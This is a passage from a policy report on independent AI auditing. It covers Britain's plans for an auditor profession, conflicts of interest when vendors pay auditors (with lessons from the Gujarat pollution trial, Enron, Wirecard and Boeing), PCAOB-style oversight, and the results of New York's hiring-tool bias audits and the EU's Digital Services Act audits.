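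Fear of being sued also gives companies a reason to buy audits. A person who claims negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and the company can point to an audit as evidence that it took such care. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is required when it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a £50,000 audit would have reduced the chance of a £5 million injury from 3 to 1 per cent. It would have prevented £100,000 of expected harm, so by Hand's test a company that skipped the audit failed to take reasonable care.

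An audit protects a company in a lawsuit only if the company has acted on the findings, since a documented fault left unfixed would help the plaintiff. Legislators can make the protection more certain. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has given companies a defence against some claims over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework. The law doesn't require an outside audit, though an audit would be a convenient way to prove conformity.

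Most of the evidence that concern about liability already leads companies to buy AI assurance comes from the firms that sell it. One evaluator told Groves and colleagues that the main purpose of the work was to reassure companies about their liability so that they could adopt AI with more confidence. This plausibly describes what customers want, but it isn't evidence of how many pay for assurance.

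### Demand without laws

Two of the 15 people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought companies don't have enough incentive to adopt assurance without regulation and liability. Another wanted annual audits to become mandatory in 2027 and the industry to use the time until then to build itself up. Most were wary of relying on regulation, because governments in Britain and America were moving away from it in 2025. Groves and colleagues therefore advise the industry to explain how assurance helps a customer's business, but warn that market demand may be too weak or scattered to sustain a profession.

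Many of the interviewees earn their living from assurance and would gain from a law that required it, but their pessimism about voluntary demand fits the other evidence. DSIT found that most customers buy assurance to protect their reputations. Its survey of 1,347 business leaders found that 98 per cent were familiar with risk assessments but only 35 per cent with red-teaming, and companies are unlikely to buy a service they aren't familiar with. Frontier Economics also lists "positive externalities" among the barriers to the market, because patients and others who benefit from assurance don't pay for it.

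Regulation can create demand for audits without bringing much work to smaller suppliers. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the EU's rules for auditing large online platforms were so demanding in practice that the work had mostly gone to the Big Four accountancy firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

### Britain's plan for a profession

DSIT's roadmap names four barriers to the growth of independent assurance. The first is quality, because buyers can't tell good services from bad ones. Certificates in AI assurance existed in September 2025, but no organisation accredited by UKAS issued any. The second barrier is skills. The third is access to information, because companies fear giving away secrets and often don't know what an assessor needs. The fourth is innovation, because test methods have to keep up with AI and investors have little incentive to fund them.

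DSIT considered three ways to improve quality.

| Model | What someone would check | DSIT's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The individual auditor | It depends on training and qualifications that hardly exist |
| Process certification | A particular method, such as a bias audit | It is slow and costly, and may imply a consensus that doesn't exist |
| Accreditation | The assurance firm | Too few standards to accredit firms against |

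It chose to start with individual auditors rather than certify their methods. Its argument draws on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval takes six months to a year on average. A certified method for testing chatbots could be out of date before it was approved, while a well-trained auditor can change her methods. However, a qualified auditor still needs a standard to audit against, and she can't do much if the vendor won't show her its test logs.

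Progress has been slow. The roadmap called for a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need. The consortium began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial period of one year. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists UKAS, BSI, NPL and the Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research organisation where Groves works, among the members. By September, techUK reported that work on all three documents was under way. A register of qualified auditors would come only after that work.

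DSIT also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance tools. Find a Tender (2026), the government's procurement site, lists a contract worth £10.5 million before tax for NPL to run a Centre for AI Measurement until March 2030. NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the fund. If the money comes out of the original £11 million, almost nothing remains for start-ups. The centre may still help them, because a small firm can't develop measurement standards alone. In the autumn, the centre was asking the public which testing problems to tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*).

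The people Groves and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed that an assurance team needs to know the technology, the law and risk management. They disagreed about what the work consists of, and some with a finance background objected to colleagues who use the word "audit" loosely. They also disagreed about who should certify auditors, and many proposed their own organisations.

Several people doubted that a certificate would mean much, and one said it was hard to know which ones implied any real ability. Experienced auditors who already have plenty of clients have little reason to sit an exam, so Groves and colleagues warn that a certificate could come to mark its holder as a beginner. They propose certifying people in separate specialisms, such as technical testing or legal review, and adding qualifications for particular industries. A medical qualification would help the hospital more than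 a general certificate, provided enough people took it.

### Too few auditors

Britain has no agreed qualification for AI auditors, so nobody knows how many qualified auditors it has. DSIT's estimate of 12,572 people includes developers' own staff, consultants, trainers and people who build software. The Alan Turing Institute's research for the roadmap found that assurance firms mostly train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. Smaller firms told DSIT they struggle to find and keep suitable people.

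The market forecasts imply a great deal of recruitment. In the 2024 estimate, each worker added about £80,000 of value. At that rate, a market of £6.53 billion would employ 81,000 people and one of £18.8 billion would employ 234,000. Elsewhere, the roadmap refers to training "tens of thousands" of AI professionals of every kind over five years.

Experienced auditors are the hardest to add quickly, because they learn by working under other experienced auditors. Suppose 300 people in the country can each lead four AI audits a year, which meets the current demand for 1,200. If demand grows by 30 per cent a year and the number of lead auditors grows by 20 per cent, then after five years customers will want about 4,500 audits and auditors will be able to carry out about 3,000.

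Some of the customers behind the other 1,500 would wait or pay more. The rest would get a shorter audit or a less experienced auditor, and a company facing a legal deadline can't wait. The hospital would probably not notice the difference, because a poor audit produces much the same report as a good one. Groves and colleagues describe a particularly dangerous case, in which someone with a general certificate assumes it qualifies her to assess a specialised field and passes a system that is unsafe there. An auditor who had only worked on hiring tools might not think to ask how a triage tool treats a patient too confused to describe his symptoms.

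Software can take over some of the work. Groves and colleagues mention AI-powered dashboards that collect a company's data and write a compliance report, and current AI agents can write tests and read logs faster than a junior auditor. But somebody has to check that these tools measure the right things. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, examined a set of AI governance tools and found that 38 per cent of them mentioned, recommended or used faulty metrics. An inexperienced auditor who relied on one of those tools would repeat its mistake for every client.

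## Who pays the auditor and who checks the auditor

A hospital can get a poor audit even from an experienced auditor. The vendor of a triage tool usually chooses the auditor, pays her and decides whether to hire her again, so she has a reason to please the company whose faults she is supposed to find.

### Why leniency pays

An auditor gains from a lenient report if it keeps a client that an honest report would have lost. She loses if somebody finds out. Leniency therefore pays when

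*qV* > *cL*

Here *V* is the profit the auditor expects from the client in future years, *q* is how much more likely the client is to stay after a lenient report, *c* is the chance that somebody exposes the report, and *L* is what exposure would cost her in fines, lawsuits and lost business.

Suppose a vendor is worth £20,000 a year to an auditor for the next five years, and a lenient report raises her chance of keeping the vendor as a client by 70 percentage points. Leniency is then worth £70,000 to her. If only one lenient report in 50 comes to light, honesty is the better financial choice only if exposure would cost her more than £3.5 million. If one in five came to light, that threshold would fall to £350,000.

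Vendors can also shop for a favourable audit, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor mistakenly passes 20 per cent of unsafe tools, and their mistakes are independent. A vendor that quietly tries four auditors and publishes only the best result has a 59 per cent chance of getting a pass for an unsafe tool. In the earlier market example, that would be enough to drive out the vendors of safe systems.

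*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence of both problems in other industries. Car owners were much less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that had failed their car. Stations with more opportunities to sell drivers other services were more likely to pass cars that didn't meet the standard.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that auditors' incentives affect their audits comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

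Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for false reports. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

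The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid her a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

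Late in the second year, the engineers also checked plants under the old system, without the auditors there expecting it. For airborne particles, those auditors had reported 73 per cent of plants just below the legal limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it) and only 7 per cent above it. The engineers found 19 per cent just below and 59 per cent above.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new system still reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just below the limit, while the engineers found 14 per cent in that range.

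Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Capping the most extreme readings lowers that estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this pattern. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

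Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They can't say which part mattered most, because they introduced the parts as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, even with some checks. And without checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee.

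### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors were already certified, and the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. Training and certifying AI auditors, as Britain plans to do, is therefore unlikely to be enough. Repeating an auditor's tests should be easier for many AI products than for factories. A second assessor can run the same version of a triage tool on the same 10,000 records, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day.

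Judgements about AI are harder to check than pollution readings. Auditors in Gujarat could use standard instruments to compare pollution with legal limits, but two honest AI auditors can disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. A bonus for matching the second auditor's findings could therefore penalise the first auditor for making a better judgement.

Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and each visit took about a day. Few firms can audit a frontier developer, and a new auditor might need months to understand the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors must learn a lot about a client. The trial therefore seems a better model for auditing hiring and triage tools, which have many vendors and more potential assessors, than for auditing frontier developers.

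The regulator's power to punish plants also mattered. In the year before the study, it had the electricity or water cut off at least once at about one plant in ten. An AI vendor may face no penalty for a bad audit result, in which case it would have little reason to improve its product, even if the auditor was honest.

### Enron, Wirecard, credit ratings and Boeing

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after overstating its profits by $1.5 billion. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen was checking work it had helped design, and an honest report would have put both fees at risk. An auditor of AI developers would be in the same position if it helped write a developer's safety framework and then had to judge whether the framework was adequate.

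Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Philippine banks probably didn't exist. Brundage and colleagues cite it as another case of auditors depending too much on large clients. Its auditor, EY, also failed for years to confirm the money directly with the bank, and instead accepted documents from Wirecard and a trustee as proof. An AI auditor makes the same mistake if it relies on logs selected by the company it is auditing.

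Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities paid rating agencies to grade them, and could choose whichever agency offered the best grade. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by bundles of loans). The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had better judgements in-house than those it published. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge for ratings upfront, which made shopping around more expensive, but the banks still chose and paid them.

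The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated so much authority to Boeing that the company certified 96 per cent of the parts of its own 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Some employees were supposed to represent the FAA while working for Boeing, so managers who wanted to meet a deadline had power over the people who were meant to be able to stop them. In internal surveys cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39 per cent reported "undue pressure" from management and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

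### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the audited developer pay. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, business customers, a pool run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. If large developers together earned $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.05 per cent would raise $50 million, enough for ten audits at $5 million each. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, but only of the risks they cover. A regulator's pool would need to pay enough for thorough work, so somebody would have to decide how much work is enough. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model, because there is so little evidence, but they wanted to see progress towards one by the end of 2026.

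Changing who pays doesn't stop a company from shopping for an auditor, so a regulator or accreditor might also choose the auditor, perhaps at random from a list of firms with the right expertise. The chosen firm may have to learn the company's systems from scratch. Regular rotation has the same drawback, and the evidence for it is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before. But a study of rotating the partner in charge of a financial audit found few benefits, although companies did correct more past accounts in the two years after a new partner arrived.

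Limits on consulting would address Andersen's problem directly. They would also deprive young audit firms of income and clients of advice from the people who know their faults best. Under the Carnegie Mellon procedure for ordinary AI products, for example, assessors are expected to help fix the problems they find. A reasonable compromise would be to let assessors give such help but bar them from later certifying the result.

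Audit fees alone can make an auditor too dependent on one client. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An AI auditor with five equally large clients would get 20 per cent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit because there are so few companies to audit.

A cooling-off period stops an auditor from going straight to work for a company she has audited, and stops a company's employee from going straight to auditing it. The people best able to audit a frontier developer often used to work for one and still own its shares, which they can't easily sell if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company. That keeps their expertise available, though the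 lead auditor may struggle to challenge a specialist who knows far more than she does.

Disclosing financial ties takes little effort, and the AEF-1 standard already requires it. But a hospital manager who reads that the vendor paid for the audit still doesn't know how much to discount the result. Even an evaluator funded by charity depends on the developer, because it needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

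Making auditors liable for false assurance would raise the cost of getting caught. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) records a proposal for this from ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audit services. But a firm worth £2 million can't pay a £100 million claim, so the threat is limited by what the auditor can pay. Brundage and colleagues worry that liability would lead auditors to refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where an audit would be most useful. A sensible rule would hold an auditor responsible for carelessness or deceit, but not for missing a fault that a competent audit could have missed.

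Auditors could also review each other's work. Raji and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which training and peer review made food-safety inspectors more accurate and consistent. Before that, inspectors had disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the rules to the same conditions. Peer review is good at catching honest inconsistencies like these, but reviewers may be lenient with colleagues who will review them next. In January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy, its auditor, Andersen, announced that it had passed a peer review by Deloitte, another large accountancy firm.

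NTIA points out that strict independence rules could leave too few qualified auditors and raise prices, while looser rules could make audits less effective. For frontier AI, it may be better to start with rules that disqualify few auditors, such as disclosure and repeat testing, and tighten the other rules as the profession grows.

### An auditor of auditors

After Enron, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. These auditors must register with the PCAOB, which sets auditing standards and re-examines selected parts of their work. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. The PCAOB can fine auditors or bar them from auditing listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, appoints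 the PCAOB's board members and approves its standards and budget.

Companies still pay their auditors under this system, although independent directors now have to do the hiring. The PCAOB's inspections make it more likely that someone will notice bad work. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which auditors subject to these inspections did better work than those the PCAOB was not allowed to inspect, and another in which inspections led weaker auditors to leave the market. But the inspectors have repeatedly found careless work and box-ticking. When they criticise a firm's quality controls, the PCAOB keeps the criticism private if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. This encourages firms to fix problems, but a company choosing an auditor in the meantime doesn't learn about them.

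Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up a similar non-profit for AI auditors. It would set standards, accredit auditors, and fine them or withdraw accreditation for serious violations. It could test an audit's quality by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the conclusions. As a non-profit, it could pay its staff more than a government agency could. Several governments would appoint its board, many board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, and its money would come from several sources, which would make it harder for one government or industry to control.

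Recent changes at the PCAOB suggest that such protections matter. In June 2026 it proposed dropping a requirement, adopted in 2024, that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Its chair also planned to overhaul inspections (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*), and by August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Some of these changes may remove useless paperwork, but audits exist for investors.

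A body to oversee AI auditors would also be difficult to staff. The PCAOB has a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). An AI equivalent could be far smaller, but it would still need people who understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of such models, so hiring 30 of them would noticeably reduce the number left to do audits.

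### Who can start an audit

Many of these remedies assume someone has already ordered an audit. Raji and colleagues point out that some of the most important discoveries about faulty AI came from people no company had hired. The US government's regular tests of facial recognition did not compare accuracy between demographic groups until outside researchers published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial systems. In 2019 the government's testers reported that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

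Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in several American industries by how they choose what to audit, how independent their auditors are, what access and training those auditors have, and what happens after an audit. The systems differ widely in who can start an audit.

| What the auditor examines | What starts the audit | Who chooses and pays the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies' accounts | A rule that covers every company | The company |
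| Children's products | A rule that covers every product | The manufacturer |
| Telecoms equipment already on sale | Random selection | The company |
| Nursing homes | A rule that covers every home | The regulator |
| Clinical trials | A complaint | The regulator |
| Medicines already on sale | Signs of risk, or a complaint | The regulator |

One paper concludes that a third-party audit may be no better than a self-assessment if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor can see and has little obligation to act on the findings. One of its examples is a voluntary audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. The auditors reviewed documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test the company's models or data. HireVue made people sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the results.

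Raji and colleagues propose a national system through which anyone could report harm from an algorithm, so that regulators could direct audits to products with repeated complaints. Some evidence suggests this could work. Complaints about nursing homes, for example, predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about problems such as bad roads, and a patient wrongly ranked last by a triage tool may never learn that software was involved. A regulator would also need to audit some products at random.

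They would also let public-interest groups, law firms and journalists become accredited auditors, instead of reserving special access for academics. A regulator could invite them to bid for particular audits or reward them for finding faults. An auditor who sold a company's secrets to a competitor could lose her accreditation.

Outside auditors can also have a stake in the result. A campaign group that raises money by exposing problems with AI has an incentive to find them, so a regulator should re-test its findings just as it would re-test a vendor's. A small vendor could also face repeated audits, perhaps prompted by a rival. The regulator could prevent this by requiring evidence of a problem before granting access and by combining similar requests into one audit.

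Raji and colleagues also want a public register with at least a summary of every audit. If auditors had to register each audit before it began, a vendor could no longer hide the audits it failed and disclose only the one it passed. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals draw selectively on research from many fields. They also note that the proposals may work only in combination, since access, for instance, may be of little use to an auditor who isn't independent.

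### Whether reputation is enough

An auditor nobody trusts has little to sell, so competition might keep auditors honest without these rules. Some evidence supports this. Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors publicly recognized for accuracy did more accurate work, particularly when they had a conflict of interest.

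Competition rewards auditors who give paying customers what they want. Most of Gujarat's plants wanted a cheap report showing that they were within pollution limits, and dozens of competing firms drove the price below the cost of the measurements. Credit-rating agencies overrated mortgage securities even though the market had only a few large, famous firms with reputations to protect. They survived the financial crisis partly because many regulations required investors to use ratings.

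The Enron scandal destroyed Andersen within a year, but the threat of losing its reputation hadn't prevented the bad audits. The staff who handled Enron stood to gain personally from keeping such a large client, while the whole firm shared the risk to its reputation. EY also had a valuable reputation to protect, yet it approved Wirecard's accounts for years.

For reputation to keep auditors careful, their mistakes must also come to light. Enron and Wirecard eventually ran out of money, and nobody could overlook two air crashes. But if a triage tool wrongly ranks a patient last and he dies, the hospital may blame his illness, and the auditor who approved the tool keeps her reputation. Publishing the results of repeat tests under each auditor's name would help hospitals choose between auditors. This would work best if hospitals or their insurers chose the auditor, because they lose money when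 an audit is wrong.

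## What the first mandatory algorithm audits achieved

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent audit of some kinds of hiring software. The European Union's largest online platforms published their first mandatory audits in late 2024. In both systems the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories used to.

### What the two laws require

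New York's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates. An independent auditor must check the tool for racial and sex bias at least once a year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

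The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has special rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 37, an independent auditor must check every year whether each company complies. The obligations range from simple ones, such as giving users a point of contact, to very broad ones, such as assessing whether recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees) endanger children or elections.

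Auditors give each obligation an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must recommend improvements unless the opinion is "positive". According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), they must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", the higher of the two levels that accountants use. The audited company publishes the report and its own response.

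These audits will soon cover the chatbot ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the extra duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*).

### The impact ratio

A New York audit centres on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 40 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.28/0.40, or 0.70. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex.

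Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool unless another law prohibits it.

Many tools give candidates a score instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which may not be how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 540 of the men and 460 of the women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 candidates, and scores follow the usual bell curve, it will invite about 60 men and 40 women, a ratio of 0.67.

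Missing data can also hide a low ratio. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 340 of 1,000 women, which again gives a ratio of 0.85. It also selects 60 of 300 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 300 were women, the true ratio would be 0.77.

Both problems are common in practice. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed all 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. It criticises the audits for using metrics that don't reflect how employers use the tools, combining data in ways that readers can't follow, and misusing "test data" in place of records of real applicants. It also shows that many tools could be below the four-fifths threshold once missing demographic data are taken into account. Yet some news outlets had reported that the law would make companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". The audits also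 don't cover age or disability.

### Who decides what the law covers

Under the city's rules, a tool requires an audit only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets these criteria.

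For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent).

Most of the others may have broken the law, but the study can't show that. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is outside the law, or might never have heard of the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, have an audit that its lawyers told it not to publish, or have put the report where the students didn't find it. Employers may also send the notice by post or email. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

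The compliance rate is highly uncertain. The 18 reports would represent a rate of 8 per cent if 60 per cent of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, and over 90 per cent if only 5 per cent did.

Employers also have reasons not to publish their audits. According to Wright and colleagues, the city's fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit might give plaintiffs evidence. Employers with low impact ratios face the greatest risk, so it is hard to learn much from the results that were published. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios in Wright's collection were above 0.8. This would be expected if the tools were fair, but also if employers with unfair tools had not published their audits.

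The EU avoids this problem because the Commission publishes a list of the companies that must have audits, so anyone can see when a report is missing. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), for example, names two platforms, Temu and XNXX, that had not published their reports by December 2025.

Companies audited under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) still have some discretion over which obligations apply to them. The second audit report published by X (2025) lists deciding this among X's responsibilities. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the year 1 DSA audit outcomes* reports that an average of 109 obligations per service were out of scope in the first year. Many exclusions are reasonable (for example, a search engine has no sellers to vet), and Deloitte expected the number to fall. Readers of an audit report can at least see which obligations were left out.

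### What auditors could see

Most employers in New York rent their hiring software from a vendor, which keeps the training data and the model. Wright and colleagues point out that employers and their auditors usually can't examine either one. The city chose to regulate employers because it has no authority over vendors based elsewhere, so the law requires audits from companies that often can't supply the evidence for them.

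*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) examined the law from the auditors' side. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary, auditors struggled to get the data they needed and worried that the law's vagueness would let dishonest companies choose flattering data or comply in name only. Industry lobbying had also helped to narrow the definition of a covered tool. The worry about flattering data seems justified, since *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules allow an audit to leave out, for example, particular periods as long as the report discloses this.

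European auditors have much stronger rights. Platforms must give them access to all relevant data, including data about algorithms. Yet in its first report on YouTube, EY declined to give any opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds similar statements in EY's other reports and in those by KPMG and Deloitte, and calls them a white flag. Access is of little use if auditors don't have to test the algorithms, and the EU's audit rules require tests only where the auditor has "reasonable doubts" about compliance. Holznagel argues that years of research and whistleblowing about recommender systems should have raised such doubts.

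### Companies that set their own benchmarks

Much of the DSA is open to interpretation. A platform must act "without undue delay", for instance, and may not show a user advertising based on profiling if it knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Someone has to decide what these phrases mean before an auditor can test whether a platform complies with them.

In its contract with Meta, EY agreed not to give opinions on legal interpretation. EY used the text of the law as its criteria, supplemented by Meta's definitions where Meta had any. Facebook took "without undue delay" to mean 72 hours when handling complaints. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as seven violations in a year, punishable by a 24-hour block. Meta counted users as minors with reasonable certainty if they gave an age under 18, so it didn't count children who claimed to be adults.

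Holznagel found no case in which EY's Facebook report rejected one of Meta's interpretations of the law. He argues that auditors cannot assess compliance with a law without deciding what it means. The auditors have a partial defence, because the EU's audit rules require them to take account of the company's benchmarks, and a court might later disagree with any stricter reading. But they could at least have said when a benchmark looked too lenient.

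Auditors also tested the same duty in different ways. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on rules for recommender systems, advertising and minors. One rule requires platforms to let users change how the system recommends content. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a change of settings. For Facebook and Instagram, EY reported checking that the option existed and was easy to find. KPMG said it couldn't get enough evidence that TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year.

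KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted such limits. EY passed YouTube on a test of identifying minors but gave no method or error rate for it. If that pattern is general, auditors who admit limits make their clients look worse. However, Solarova and colleagues studied only four reports and could not see the confidential annexes. They want auditors to create simulated users and record what the algorithm shows them. For example, an auditor could set up accounts that behave like those of 14-year-olds and record which advertisements they receive, without relying on the platform's description of its system.

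Auditors also read duties unrelated to algorithms leniently. Platforms must let users declare that a post is an advertisement, and DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that every platform passed even though auditors interpreted this duty in different ways.

Clearer official guidance seems to help. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), most companies were comparing their measures with these guidelines by the third round of reports. Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and failed Pornhub on protecting minors for the second year running.

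### What happened after the audits

In New York, enforcement depends on complaints. Wright and colleagues note that the law gives the city's consumer and worker protection department no power to demand evidence on its own initiative, and gives job seekers no right to sue. Few applicants can know whether a tool influenced the decision about them, so they are badly placed to complain. Consumer Reports was one of the organisations behind the study, and its account, *New Research*, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits.

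The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 possible violations. Both teams were applying the same law, so its loopholes can't explain the difference. The 17 violations are only "possible" because the loopholes still let an employer argue that its tool isn't covered.

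In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. They expect stricter enforcement, though their firm sells bias audits and would benefit from it.

The European Commission has far more power, but its investigations unexpectedly led auditors to withhold some opinions. EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's obligations because the Commission was investigating them and might have evidence that EY hadn't seen. An industry group that includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte had recommended this approach. In the first round, nine of the 19 services had several obligations without an opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025). This seems to have been mostly because of investigations.

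An auditor can report what its own evidence shows without knowing what a regulator has in its files, as FTI did in the first audit of X. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI was the only first-round auditor to fail a platform on its duties to assess and reduce risks to society. FTI found, for example, that X hadn't properly examined how its recommender system affected those risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its opinion on the matters under investigation.

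The Commission has since imposed fines including €120 million on X for breaking transparency rules and €550 million on AliExpress. It bases such decisions on its own findings, so the fines are not evidence that the audits worked. Still, a platform that ignores a critical audit risks a larger penalty than a New York employer does.

### Whether later rounds improved

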